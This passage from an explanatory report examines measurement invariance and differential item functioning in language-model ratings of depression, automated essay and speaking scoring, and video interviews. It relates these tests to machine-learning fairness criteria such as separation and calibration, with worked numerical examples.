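Such a test would also show less than the same test of a questionnaire, where the factor model describes how people's answers to the nine items relate to their depression. When a language model produces all nine ratings from one essay, the factor model partly describes associations that the language model has learned. For example, if the language model usually infers poor sleep from low mood, its ratings of the two will be related even among people who sleep well.

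Invariance could come from a language model applying one pattern to everyone. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) asked several language models about depression in people from different cultures. Clinical research has found that typical symptoms differ between cultures, but the models' responses largely followed the same ranking of symptoms whichever culture the prompt described.

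As with a questionnaire, a bias shared by all the ratings would look like impact, a real difference between the groups. If a language model underestimated men's depression by 0.5 standard deviations because men write less about their feelings, and lowered all nine ratings accordingly, every level of invariance could still hold.

DIF in the ratings could come from the language model or, if developers trained the model on people's answers, from the questionnaire. Testing both the ratings and the questionnaire scores for DIF in the same people helps to separate the two sources.

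| DIF in people's own answers to an item | DIF in the model's ratings of it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has learned the questionnaire's bias, or the symptom shows itself differently in the two groups |
| No | Yes | The model interprets the evidence for this symptom differently by group |
| Yes | No | The model has not learned the bias, or it applies one pattern to everyone |
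| No | No | Neither source shows bias in this item, but all the ratings could share a bias |

A stronger test puts people's answers and the model's ratings into a single factor model, with some of the answers as anchors. If all loadings were 0.8, the underestimate of 0.5 in men's depression would appear as DIF of 0.4 in each of the nine ratings. The factor model should also allow a person's answer about a symptom to correlate with the model's rating of that symptom beyond what θ explains. The data that Ganesan and colleagues used would suit this test because they include essays and PHQ-9 answers from 571 women and 388 men.

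## What have studies of automated scoring and automated interviews found?

Researchers who check automated scoring for group bias usually ask one of three questions. The first is whether the model raises or lowers scores by the same amount, on average, in every group. The second is whether it agrees with human raters equally often in every group. The third is whether people who write or speak equally well get the same score, whatever their group. Only the third tests invariance, and a model can pass either of the other tests and still fail this one.

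Most scoring models are trained on human ratings, so comparing their scores with those ratings can reveal bias that the models add, but not bias that they learned from the ratings.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

The most common check is the standardised mean difference. For each group, the analyst subtracts the average human score from the average machine score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. This shows how closely the two averages match, and analysts usually worry about values beyond 0.10 in either direction.

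This check can flag a model that treats everyone alike if the model pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, as Loukina and colleagues found with their noisy model.

Johnson and colleagues brought psychometric methods to automated scoring in 2022. In 2023, two of them described two tests that compare groups at equal true quality. They define an answer's true score, T, as the average score it would get from all the raters who might have judged it. The first test uses a factor model:

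H = T + ε

M = γ_g + λ_g T + δ

Here H is a human rating, M is the machine score, and ε is the rater's error. The human ratings serve as anchor items, and the machine score is the item being tested. If γ, λ and the variance of δ are the same in every group, answers with the same true score have the same distribution of machine scores. The analyst needs a second human rating for some answers to estimate how large ε is from the disagreement between raters.

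The second test is errors-in-variables regression. The analyst regresses the machine score on the human rating and group, after subtracting the variance of the raters' errors from the variance of the ratings. Suppose two groups have average true scores of 0 and 0.5, with a variance of 1 within each group. The raters' errors have a variance of 0.25, and everyone's machine score is 0.9 times their true score.

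An ordinary regression would estimate a slope of 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.72 and therefore predict a gap of 0.36 between the groups' average machine scores. The real gap is 0.45, so the remaining 0.09 would look like bias. Subtracting the error variance gives a slope of 0.9 / (1.25 − 0.25) = 0.9, which raises the predicted gap to 0.45 and removes the false bias. The corrected regression tests only for a constant gap, whereas the factor model can also detect differences in slope or scatter.

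The two researchers tried both tests on three questions from a reading test for American middle school students, all about a passage on an animal species. The first two asked for evidence from the passage, and about 18,500 students answered each. The third asked which of two positions was more persuasive, and about 16,200 students answered it. A second person had rated about 5% of the answers. The scoring model was a lasso regression whose features were pairs of neighbouring letters.

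On the first two questions, the largest differences between any two of the seven racial and ethnic groups were about 0.05 and 0.06 points on a three-point scale. Both tests found a statistically significant difference on the first question, but only the factor model did on the second. Differences were larger on the third question, which used a four-point scale. The table shows how much machine scoring raised or lowered each group's scores on that question, compared with the average student and at equal true scores.

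| Group | Points | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | +0.108 | +0.155 |
| Multiracial | +0.066 | +0.095 |
| White | +0.038 | +0.054 |
| Hispanic | −0.060 | −0.086 |
| Black | −0.084 | −0.121 |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | −0.095 | −0.137 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | −0.116 | −0.167 |

To find the cause, the researchers estimated DIF in each letter pair and multiplied it by the pair's weight in the model. Four of the five pairs that most favoured Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students came from words in the question, such as "two", "sides" and "persuasive", which Asian students repeated more often. Asian students also used a wider range of letter pairs, averaging 127 distinct pairs compared with 82. This difference alone accounted for about 0.07 points of the gap.

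These results concern only the bias that the model added, because both tests assume that the human ratings are fair. The model was also a simple demonstration, and its scores on the third question correlated 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.88 between two raters. A better model would have less room for such errors, but the example shows how a model can reward something that raters did not.

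Estimates for small groups are less reliable. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test that is more robust when samples are small.

### Spoken English and the raters' own bias

Analysts who also want to look for bias in the human ratings need a matching variable that does not depend on those ratings. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) compares children with the same overall proficiency in English. It uses one speaking question from a test for children learning English in American schools. The children were in grades 2 and 3, and half of their answers lasted less than five seconds. BERT scored transcripts of 9,505 answers as 0, 1 or 2.

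The researchers compared boys with girls, and Spanish speakers with speakers of six other languages. They found no significant DIF in either the machine scores or the human ratings. For Vietnamese speakers, however, the p-value for a difference in difficulty was 0.0025, just above the cut-off of 0.0018 that the researchers used to allow for 14 tests. The standard version of their correction, at the 5% level, would have set the cut-off at 0.0036 and made the difference significant. This weakens the evidence against DIF, which also comes from a single very short task.

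A larger study by Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, used three speaking questions for each of two age groups, with 8,377 pupils in grades 2 and 3 and 6,623 in grades 9 to 12. The researchers matched pupils on their proficiency in listening, reading and writing, leaving out speaking so that any bias in speaking scores could not affect the matching. They divided pupils into ten bands of proficiency and compared scores within each band, first using human ratings and then BERT's scores.

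The study tested whether pupils with equal levels of a related construct received equal scores, and it separated the DIF already in the human ratings from the DIF that BERT added. It compared each of nine language groups with Spanish speakers and averaged the size of the DIF, ignoring its direction. Among the older pupils, the average was 0.196 standard deviations in the human ratings, which counts as moderate, and 0.025 higher in BERT's scores (95% confidence interval for the increase 0.011 to 0.039). DIF by gender was weak in both age groups, as was DIF by language among the younger pupils.

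Longer answers generally showed more DIF. Among the older pupils, DIF by language in the human ratings was 0.184 standard deviations larger on the longest question than on the shortest. On the longest question, BERT added 0.032 standard deviations of DIF.

The direction of the differences also varied. In the younger group, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages scored lower than Spanish speakers with the same proficiency in the other skills. In the older group, speakers of nearly every other language scored higher than Spanish speakers.

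The average of 0.196 ignores the direction of differences, so chance differences cannot cancel and the average would be above zero even without DIF. With 200 people in a focal group, chance would contribute up to about 0.06. More importantly, the study does not establish that the raters were biased, because speaking is a different skill from reading and writing. If Spanish-speaking teenagers speak English less well than other learners who read and write it equally well, accurate ratings would show the same pattern. The study's estimate of what BERT added is more secure, because the comparison used the same pupils and the same matching variable.

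BERT scored transcripts, which do not record accents, yet DIF was no smaller in its scores. Kwako and colleagues concluded that pupils with identical transcripts could not have received different scores because of their gender or language. That is true of the scoring itself, but BERT was trained on scores from raters who did hear accents. If those raters marked down an accent, BERT could learn to give lower scores to words or phrases common among people who have it.

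Transcription errors did not seem to affect the machine scores much. Among the older pupils, the transcription software got 26% of words wrong for Vietnamese speakers and 17% overall, but the difference between human and machine scores was not significant for any single language group.

### Essays scored by language models

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, studied 25,488 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They trained XLNet, a 2019 language model that can handle long texts, to reproduce the human scores, and tested it on 10,356 essays. They then compared the machine scores of students from different groups whose essays had the same human score.

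| Comparison | Difference in machine score (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Girls minus boys | +0.06 | Yes |
| Black minus white students | −0.07 | Yes |
| Hispanic minus white students | −0.06 | No |
| Asian minus white students | +0.07 | No |
| Economically disadvantaged minus other students | −0.10 | No |
| English learners minus other students | −0.10 | No |
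| Students with disabilities minus other students | −0.07 | No |

Kwako and Ormerod concluded that XLNet slightly magnified the group differences already in the human scores. But error in the human scores could produce this pattern even if XLNet were unbiased. Two people rated each essay, and their agreement was 0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which suggests that their combined rating has a reliability of roughly 0.85. If one group's essays were 0.5 standard deviations worse on average, an unbiased model would then score that group about 0.07 standard deviations lower than other students with the same human score. Rater error could therefore account for much of what Kwako and Ormerod found. They tested whether students from different groups with the same human score get the same model score, which is close to a test of invariance but not the same.

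The researchers also tested whether XLNet's internal representation of an essay could predict the writer's group, since a model can copy label bias only if it has information about group. The representation usually predicted group weakly or not at all. The exception was an essay topic about distance learning, where it identified English learners with an agreement of 0.75.

Large language models can also score essays from instructions alone. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way on essays from the same American collection. According to FutureEd, an education policy organisation, GPT-4o gave lower grades than human raters did, with a small extra penalty for Asian American students. The Hechinger Report, a news outlet, noted that GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that people had given a 5.

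The extra penalty reported for Asian American students is a difference in average error, so it shows only that the groups' average errors differ. GPT-4o marked down many strong essays heavily, so the penalty could arise because Asian American students wrote more strong essays. Comparing essays with the same true score would show whether any penalty remained.

Huang and Wilson (2025) used 541 essays by pupils in grades 3 and 4 to compare three newer models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with an older system that scores essays from a fixed set of features. The language models produced smaller disparities for English learners than the older system did, but did not eliminate them. Having so few essays would make it difficult to match English learners closely with other pupils at every level of writing skill.

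*Artificial intelligence bias on English language learners* examined machine scoring of 21 test questions. It checked whether the scoring was equally accurate for English learners and other students, and whether the gap between their average scores was the same under human and machine scoring. It found no problem on either check when the data included about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, but concerns could arise with only about 200. Neither check compares students with the same level of skill, so even the larger samples leave the question of invariance open.

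### Does a writer's first language affect the score?

For *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 480 essays. The model then scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, including 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed used the human score as the matching variable, which is available in the public data only as low, medium or high.

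The model's errors went in different directions for different language groups, but a comparison of overall accuracy would show little difference, because the model put between 76% and 80% of each group's essays in the same band as the human raters. Among essays that people had rated high, the model matched the human rating for 86% of those by German speakers and only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Among essays rated medium, it matched the rating for 64% of those by German speakers and 92% of those by Japanese speakers.

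The cause was that in every band, the model gave higher average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The number of training essays from each group did not explain this difference. Korean speakers had written 56 of the essays and Spanish speakers 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

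Gayed cautions that the bands are coarse. European writers' "medium" essays may be better, on average, than East Asian writers', in which case the model would be right to score them higher. We can roughly estimate how much this matters from the share of essays in each band. Human raters put 43% of the European group's essays in the high band and 7% in the low band, compared with 22% in the high band and 15% in the low band for the East Asian group. The last column of the table shows the gaps we would expect from a model whose scores matched true quality on average, assuming that human scores in each region follow a normal distribution and have a reliability of 0.8.

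| Human rating | Gap between European and East Asian groups | Gap expected without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | About 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | About 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | About 0.25 |

Coarse score bands and rater error could explain most of the gap among highly rated essays, but only about half of it among the others. So the model probably adds some bias of its own, though confirming this would require the full human scores. The comparison also depends on the human ratings being fair.

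An earlier study found a similar result for German speakers. Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 TOEFL essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. This study also compares average errors. The German speakers' higher scores are unlikely to result simply from the model pulling scores towards the middle, because that would lower the scores of a strong group like theirs.

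Researchers can avoid the matching problem by changing an answer's wording while keeping its content the same. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring* tests GPT-4o's scoring of answers to mathematics questions this way. Each answer has one version with features of African American English and another in standard American English, so any consistent difference in their scores comes from the wording. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which language models scored essays differently when researchers added or removed such features. Such comparisons do not measure the total difference between groups, whose answers may also differ in other ways.

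### Video interviews

Louis Hickman and colleagues have also trained models to predict personality from video. Tay and colleagues explain that personality labels typically come from people's own questionnaire answers or from observers' ratings, and that the choice affects what an analyst can learn about bias.

Women generally describe themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and neurotic than men do. A model might reproduce or remove these differences, but, as with a questionnaire, its average scores alone would not show whether it is biased.

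When a model predicts suitability for hiring, its training label is probably a rating by an interviewer or another observer. Suppose observers rate women 0.3 standard deviations lower than equally suitable men, and a model trained on their ratings lowers women's scores by a further 0.05. Comparing men and women with the same observer rating would reveal only the 0.05. Comparing those with the same score on an unbiased and independent measure of suitability, such as a work sample test, would reveal the whole gap of 0.35.

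Researchers can adapt the methods for automated essay scoring to the first of these comparisons if several observers rate some of the interviews. But if all the observers react to the same irrelevant feature of a video, such as poor lighting, the methods would treat their shared reaction as part of the true rating.

Tay and colleagues warned that biased interview scores could disproportionately exclude women and racial minorities from jobs. They also noted in 2022 that concerns about bias in automated psychological assessment were largely untested.

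### How common are these tests?

Researchers who have run DIF tests on automated scores describe such work as rare, based on their impressions rather than a count of studies. Kwako and colleagues wrote in 2022 that studies of bias in language processing had not used DIF analysis, and in 2023 that research on automated speaking tests seldom reported any analysis of bias.

Kwako and Ormerod wrote in 2024 that no public dataset would allow a DIF analysis of automated scores, because such an analysis needs a set of unbiased items for matching students.

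Public data also make it hard to correct for rater error. At least two people rated every essay in the American and TOEFL collections, but the public versions contain only a final score or a band. Publishing the separate ratings, even for only some of the essays, would let other researchers estimate the error. The analysis of the reading test needed second ratings for only about 5% of the answers.

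## How do these tests relate to the fairness criteria of machine learning?

Fairness researchers in machine learning usually examine a model's decisions rather than its measurements. Most of their criteria for comparing groups are versions of independence, separation or sufficiency, and testing specialists worked with a counterpart of each in the 1970s. Measurement invariance closely resembles separation. But when scores contain error and the groups differ in the construct being measured, measurement invariance conflicts with the version of sufficiency that applies to scores.

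### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Let D be a decision, such as whether to hire an applicant, and let Y be the true state that the decision should match, such as whether the applicant can do the job. Each is either 1 or 0, and G is the group. Independence means that every group has the same chance of a positive decision:

P(D = 1 | G) = P(D = 1)

In employment testing, a violation of independence is called adverse impact. Under US guidelines from 1978, a selection procedure has adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the Golden Rule case of 1984, an insurance company argued that an ETS licensing test was unfair because black candidates passed less often. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), an article in *Psychometrika*, notes as a weakness of independence that choosing applicants at random would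 satisfy it.

Separation means that people in the same true state have the same chance of a positive decision, whatever their group:

P(D = 1 | Y, G) = P(D = 1 | Y)

Nancy Cole's 1973 proposal applied this condition only to people who would succeed (Y = 1). Separation also requires equal chances for those who would fail. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace that fuller condition to a 1976 article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick.

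Sufficiency means that people who receive the same decision are equally likely to be in a given true state:

P(Y = 1 | D, G) = P(Y = 1 | D)

In 1973, Robert Linn described one part of this condition, that the same share of selected people should succeed in every group. He did not recommend it as a definition of fairness.

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a model screens 1,000 men, of whom 200 are depressed, and 1,000 women, of whom 400 are. For both sexes, it flags 80% of depressed people and 10% of the others.

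| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Other people flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Share of everyone flagged | 24% | 38% |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 67% | 84% |

The model satisfies separation but not independence or sufficiency. Two 2017 papers, one by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and one by Alexandra Chouldechova, made this kind of conflict between criteria well known in machine learning. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) explains that the conflict follows from Bayes' theorem. If depression is more common in one group, a test with the same error rates in both groups must have different predictive values in each.

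As mentioned earlier, Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that criteria for fair testing conflict. His proof compares the correlation that each criterion requires between group membership and test scores. The table applies his formulas, as given by Hutchinson and Mitchell, to a case where job performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores.

| Criterion | Required correlation between group and score |
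|---|---|
| Cleary's common regression line, related to sufficiency | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Thorndike's selection in proportion to success | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score at equal performance, related to separation | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Independence | 0 |

If the test predicted performance perfectly, the first three values would all be 0.2. As the test becomes less accurate, Cleary's criterion requires a larger difference between the groups' scores, while the criterion related to separation requires a smaller one.

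### Why invariance resembles separation

If we replace the response X with a decision and θ with the true state Y, the equation for measurement invariance, P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ), becomes the fairness criterion called separation. Both conditions require that group makes no difference to the response or decision once we know the true state.

The *Psychometrika* article nevertheless argues that DIF and separation are not strictly parallel. In machine learning, the true state is often an observable outcome, such as whether a student dropped out of college, whereas θ in a DIF analysis is continuous and unobserved. An item response is also evidence about θ rather than a decision about the person, and it often contributes to the matching score.

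A model's prediction of depression is evidence about θ, like an item response, but it does not normally contribute to the questionnaire total that analysts use for matching. The difference between a latent and an observed true state matters more, because it allows an invariant test to violate separation.

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, demonstrate this with an example. An applicant is suitable if θ is above 0, and an employer accepts everyone whose test score is above 0. Each score equals θ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The employer therefore wrongly rejects about 16% of applicants whose θ is 1 and 2% of those whose θ is 2, regardless of group.

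In one group, 80% of applicants have a θ of 1 and 20% have a θ of 2. In the other group, the percentages are reversed. Every applicant is suitable, so separation requires equal rejection rates. But the employer rejects 13% of the first group and 5% of the second, because more of the first group are close to the cutoff.

The same could happen in depression screening. If depressed women are, on average, more severely depressed than depressed men, an invariant questionnaire will miss a larger share of the depressed men. An auditor who finds such a gap should compare men and women at several levels of severity before concluding that the questionnaire is biased.

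An invariant test can still produce substantial differences between groups. Borsboom and colleagues simulated such a test for two groups whose average θ differed by one standard deviation, with an employer accepting the top 5% or 25% of applicants. The share of suitable applicants who were accepted differed consistently between the groups, by 5 to 10 percentage points. With less reliable tests, the share of accepted applicants who were suitable differed by as much as 20 percentage points.

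Heesen and Romeijn corrected part of the mathematics for groups with different spreads of θ, and showed that the main result holds for a broad family of distributions, not only normal ones, as long as people with a higher θ have a higher chance of acceptance. They also point out that this result is stronger than the 2017 results. Under the 2017 results, a test can have equal error rates if its predictive values differ, but an invariant test will generally have both unequal predictive values and unequal error rates.

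### The conflict between invariance and calibration

Calibration extends the idea of sufficiency from decisions to scores. Here, a score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Cleary's definition of test bias rests on this idea. Under that definition, a test is biased for a group if the common regression line consistently predicts outcomes that are too high or too low for its members. Cleary thought the word "unfair" applied particularly when the predictions were too low.

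Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that a test generally cannot satisfy both Cleary's definition and measurement invariance if the groups differ in average θ. To see why, suppose that a score x is the sum of θ and a random error:

x = θ + e

The average θ in group g is μ_g. Within each group, θ and e are independent and normally distributed, and their variances are the same in both groups. The test's reliability is r. The test is invariant because people with the same θ have the same distribution of scores in both groups.

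As with the labels discussed earlier, the expected θ at a given score lies between that score and the group's average:

E(θ | x, g) = (1 − r)μ_g + r x

Truman Kelley published this formula in 1927. The table applies it to a test with a reliability of 0.5 and two groups with average θ values of 0.5 and 0.

| Score | Expected θ in the group with the higher mean | Expected θ in the group with the lower mean |
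|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The gap is always (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, because high scores in the lower-mean group contain more positive measurement error on average. If later job performance depends on θ the same way in both groups, the higher-mean group's regression line will overpredict the lower-mean group's performance. A single line fitted to equal numbers from both groups will also overpredict for the lower-mean group and underpredict for the higher-mean group, though by less. The test is then biased by Cleary's definition even though it has no measurement bias.

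An analyst could fix the predictions by using group membership to replace x with (1 − r)μ_g + r x. But this would break invariance, because two people from different groups, both with a θ of 1, would have expected scores of 0.75 and 0.50.

A biased test can also produce calibrated scores. Suppose the test scores everyone in the lower group half a point too low. At any score, that group's expected θ is then 0.25 higher than it would be without the bias, which makes the two groups' regression lines identical. The test satisfies Cleary's definition only because it is biased against the lower group. *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations* warns that a real difference between groups can hide a lack of invariance in this way.

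The conflict disappears if the test is perfectly reliable or if θ has the same distribution in both groups. Equal averages are not enough, because if θ varies more in one group, the test is more reliable there and the regression lines have different slopes.

The conflict is small when the test is highly reliable. With a reliability of 0.9, the gap in the example would be only 0.05. But Borsboom and colleagues caution that a test can be much less reliable among the applicants to one college than in the general population, because people tend to apply to colleges that suit their scores, so applicants to the same college have similar scores.

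The apparent direction of bias can also depend on which variable the analyst holds constant. Suppose that job performance, like the test score, equals θ plus error and has a reliability of 0.5. Among people with the same test score, members of the lower group perform 0.25 worse on average, so the test seems to favour them. Among people with the same performance, members of the lower group score 0.25 lower on the test on average, so it seems to be biased against them. Both differences appear even though the test is invariant. Economists studying pay discrimination met a similar problem, because comparing the pay of equally qualified men and women can give a different answer from comparing the qualifications of equally paid men and women.

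Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, examined both kinds of invariance in SAT data from students who enrolled at 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. Studies usually find that admissions tests overpredict the college grades of ethnic minorities and underpredict those of women. Culpepper and colleagues compared ordinary regressions with a method that corrects for measurement error in the predictors. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant intercept differences between racial and ethnic groups were no longer significant after the correction. Some may have lost significance only because such corrections tend to make estimates less precise.

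They also found that black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the mathematics test than white students with the same value of the latent variable. This estimate assumes that at least one of the other measures, which included the writing test and school grades, works the same way in both groups. This bias should, by itself, make the test underpredict black students' grades, but studies usually find that tests overpredict them. A college that checked only its predictions could therefore conclude that the mathematics test favours black students.

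### Which criterion suits which claim?

A developer who claims that a model measures depression in the same way in men and women needs evidence of invariance. Calibration is the evidence needed to claim that a given score corresponds to the same risk of hospital admission in both groups. Evidence for one claim does not support the other. If the groups differ in average θ and the scores are unreliable, passing one check is a reason to expect the model to fail the other.

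Invariance has another advantage for measurement, because a score that uses group averages depends on the population those averages came from. If an organisation applied the adjusted score from the example to a new population in which the groups had the same average θ, the groups' average scores would still differ by 0.25. The original, invariant scores would correctly show no average difference.

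Borsboom and colleagues also prefer to define test bias as a lack of measurement invariance. They argue that predictive definitions depend on arbitrary choices about which outcome to use and when to measure it. But they do not equate invariance with fairness, because an invariant test can still make more mistakes about one group than another.

The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, distinguishes between using a test to learn about a person and using it as a contest. A doctor should aim for the most accurate diagnosis and may use group membership to improve it. An employer choosing between two applicants with the same score should not prefer one because of their group. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they worry that if more of the people hired or admitted from one group then fail, this could feed prejudice against that group.

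Professional bodies have sometimes favoured predictive criteria for bias. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* presented equal regression lines as a broadly accepted definition of the absence of bias. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology also favoured predictive criteria in its 2003 principles for employee selection. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) criticised the *Standards* definition because equal regression lines are a sign of measurement bias if groups differ in average θ.

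This objection is correct about measurement, but calibration still matters because colleges and employers use tests to forecast performance. Consistent errors about one group have consequences whatever their cause. If a test underpredicts women's grades, a college that relies on it will reject some women who would have done better than the men it admits.

Some research requires neither criterion. Borsboom gives the example of studying whether alcohol affects cognitive functioning in English speakers and Spanish speakers separately. A test that is harder in one language can still rank people correctly within each group. But if the test also measures education, it can distort the results within each group too.

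The *Psychometrika* article recommends establishing that a test measures the same construct in every group before applying machine-learning fairness criteria to decisions based on it. This order makes sense, but it does not remove the conflict, because adjusting invariant scores by group to improve forecasts would make them non-invariant. An organisation that needs both a measurement and a forecast can keep the invariant score as its measure of how depressed each person is and use that score to calculate a separate forecast. The forecast can also use group membership where this is lawful and appropriate, as it may be in medicine.

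## When is a difference in functioning not bias?

Tests for DIF can show that people from two groups respond differently at the same level of θ, but not why. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of detection methods, therefore treats a flag as a reason to inspect an item's content and purpose, not as proof that the item is unfair. A flagged model needs the same inspection. The difference may come from something irrelevant to the construct, or from a part of the construct that the matching variable leaves out.

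### Items that measure two things

Many psychometricians explain DIF by a second attribute that affects people's answers. Robin Shealy, William Stout and others developed this account in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, describe it in detail. One of their examples is a mathematics test with story problems, which pupils have to read before they can solve them. In a simple version of the model, the log-odds of a correct answer are

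a1θ + a2η + d

where θ is ability in mathematics, η (eta) is reading ability, and d is how easy the item is. The numbers a1 and a2 show how strongly the answer depends on each ability. For the item to have DIF, a2 must not be zero, and pupils from the two groups who are equally good at mathematics must differ in reading.

Suppose a1 is 1, a2 is 0.7 and d is 0, and English learners read one unit less well than native speakers with the same ability in mathematics. If θ is 0 and the native speakers' η is 0, 50% of native speakers and 33% of English learners will answer correctly. This difference of 0.7 in log-odds is large enough for ETS to put the item in class C. On a purely numerical item, where a2 is 0, both groups would be equally likely to answer correctly.

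Comparing the groups' overall reading averages can mislead. Suppose two groups read equally well on average, but one is a standard deviation weaker in mathematics, and the two abilities correlate 0.4 within each group. Among pupils with the same mathematical ability, those from the weaker group will read 0.4 standard deviations better on average, so the story problem will favour them.

Whether the DIF is bias depends on what the test should measure. If reading is irrelevant to the construct, the story problem is biased against English learners. But a test of whether pupils can use mathematics in everyday life may reasonably require them to understand a written problem. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) states that test developers should remove an item if the second attribute is not part of the construct, but that keeping the item may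 be reasonable otherwise.

If both abilities belong to the construct, analysts should match people on both. Ackerman and Ma simulated a 30-item test on which some items depended mostly on one ability and some mostly on the other. Matching people on one ability alone left 22 items showing DIF in every simulated data set, matching on the number of correct answers left 18, and matching on both abilities left none. In practice, analysts have only imperfect estimates of each ability, so they can't expect matching to remove DIF this completely.

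DIF can also arise when groups have identical abilities but use them differently. In another simulation, one group could make up for weakness in one ability with strength in a second, while the other group needed both to solve certain items. Three of the four affected items showed DIF in 65% to 85% of the data sets. Groups could differ in this way if only one group's teachers had taught pupils to combine the pieces of information in a story problem. If combining information is part of the construct, the DIF reflects a real difference in skill, though it may still be unfair to penalise pupils for something they weren't taught.

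### Why flagged items are hard to explain

Ackerman and Ma describe a large testing company that asked its editors to explain DIF results, sometimes mixing in items without DIF as a check. A question about when an attendant would stop pumping if a customer wanted "30 pounds of air" in a flat tyre favoured men, perhaps because men tend to know more about cars. But Ackerman and Ma offer no explanation for why a question about the extra chromosome in Klinefelter's syndrome favoured black test-takers.

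Test developers often rely on reviewers' judgment. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* supports approving items with slight to moderate DIF when reviewers find no cause for bias. That is reasonable if many flags are false alarms. But if reviewers often can't explain real DIF, their failure to find a cause is weak evidence that there isn't one. Retesting the item on new people would help distinguish a stable difference from chance.

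### Dialect in a writing score

A trained model can also respond to a second attribute. Suppose a model scores essays with features of African American English 0.5 points lower than equally well-argued essays in standard English. If the score should measure only the quality of the argument, the whole 0.5 is bias. If the scoring guide also rewards standard grammar, and this justifies a 0.2-point deduction, the other 0.3 is still bias because the model weights grammar too heavily. An analyst could estimate the excess by matching students on separate human ratings of argument and grammar, if those ratings are fair and reliable.

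Statistical analysis can't show whether a writing test ought to reward standard English. Developers should decide this before they see the results. Otherwise, they could excuse any gap between groups by adding its cause to the definition of good writing.

For some constructs, it is less debatable whether a difference in functioning is bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that when language models rated tweets on various traits from one to five, tweets in African American Vernacular English tended to get lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. It is hard to see how dialect could be a legitimate part of those traits.

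### A relevant item can still distort the total

Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as "benign" when an item reflects a part of the attribute that appears differently in the two groups. Crying, a real symptom of depression, may be an example, since depressed women may cry more while depressed men become more irritable. Removing the crying item would then discard useful information about women.

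However, keeping it does not make the total score fair. A questionnaire that asks about crying but not irritability will give women higher totals than equally depressed men, and so will a model that counts sad words but not angry ones. Developers therefore need to check whether the whole set of items or features covers how each group expresses the construct.

### When informants disagree

In *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022) argue that psychologists often test for invariance where differences between groups are part of what they want to measure. Their example is youth mental health, where parents, teachers and young people often answer similar questions about the same young person. These reports agree poorly, with an average correlation of 0.28 in both a meta-analysis of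 119 studies and a later one of 341.

Parents and teachers may disagree about a child's behaviour because parents mostly see children at home and teachers see them at school, and children may behave differently in the two places. De Los Reyes and colleagues cite research that compared parents' and teachers' reports with independent observations of young children. When only the parent or only the teacher reported disruptive behaviour, the child's behaviour tended to depend on the setting. Some disagreement may still be error, for instance if a depressed parent sees a child's behaviour too negatively.

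They also cite a study in which adolescents in acute care were especially likely to receive intensive treatment, including antipsychotics and seclusion, if their parents reported emotional problems that the adolescents did not. This is weaker evidence that the parents were right, because clinicians may have acted on what the parents told them.

De Los Reyes and colleagues conclude that invariance tests treat informative disagreement as error, and they call for a moratorium on using the tests to study differences between informants. If researchers removed every item that worked differently for parents and teachers, clinicians could lose the items that show where a child needs help.

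The warning about removing items is convincing, but an invariance test does not have to treat all disagreement as error. A factor model can give each child one level of θ at home and another at school. Suppose a child's disruptiveness (θ) is 0 at home and 1 at school, and every item has a loading of 0.8 and the same intercept for both informants. The teacher's expected answers will be 0.8 higher on every item, even though the questionnaire is invariant.

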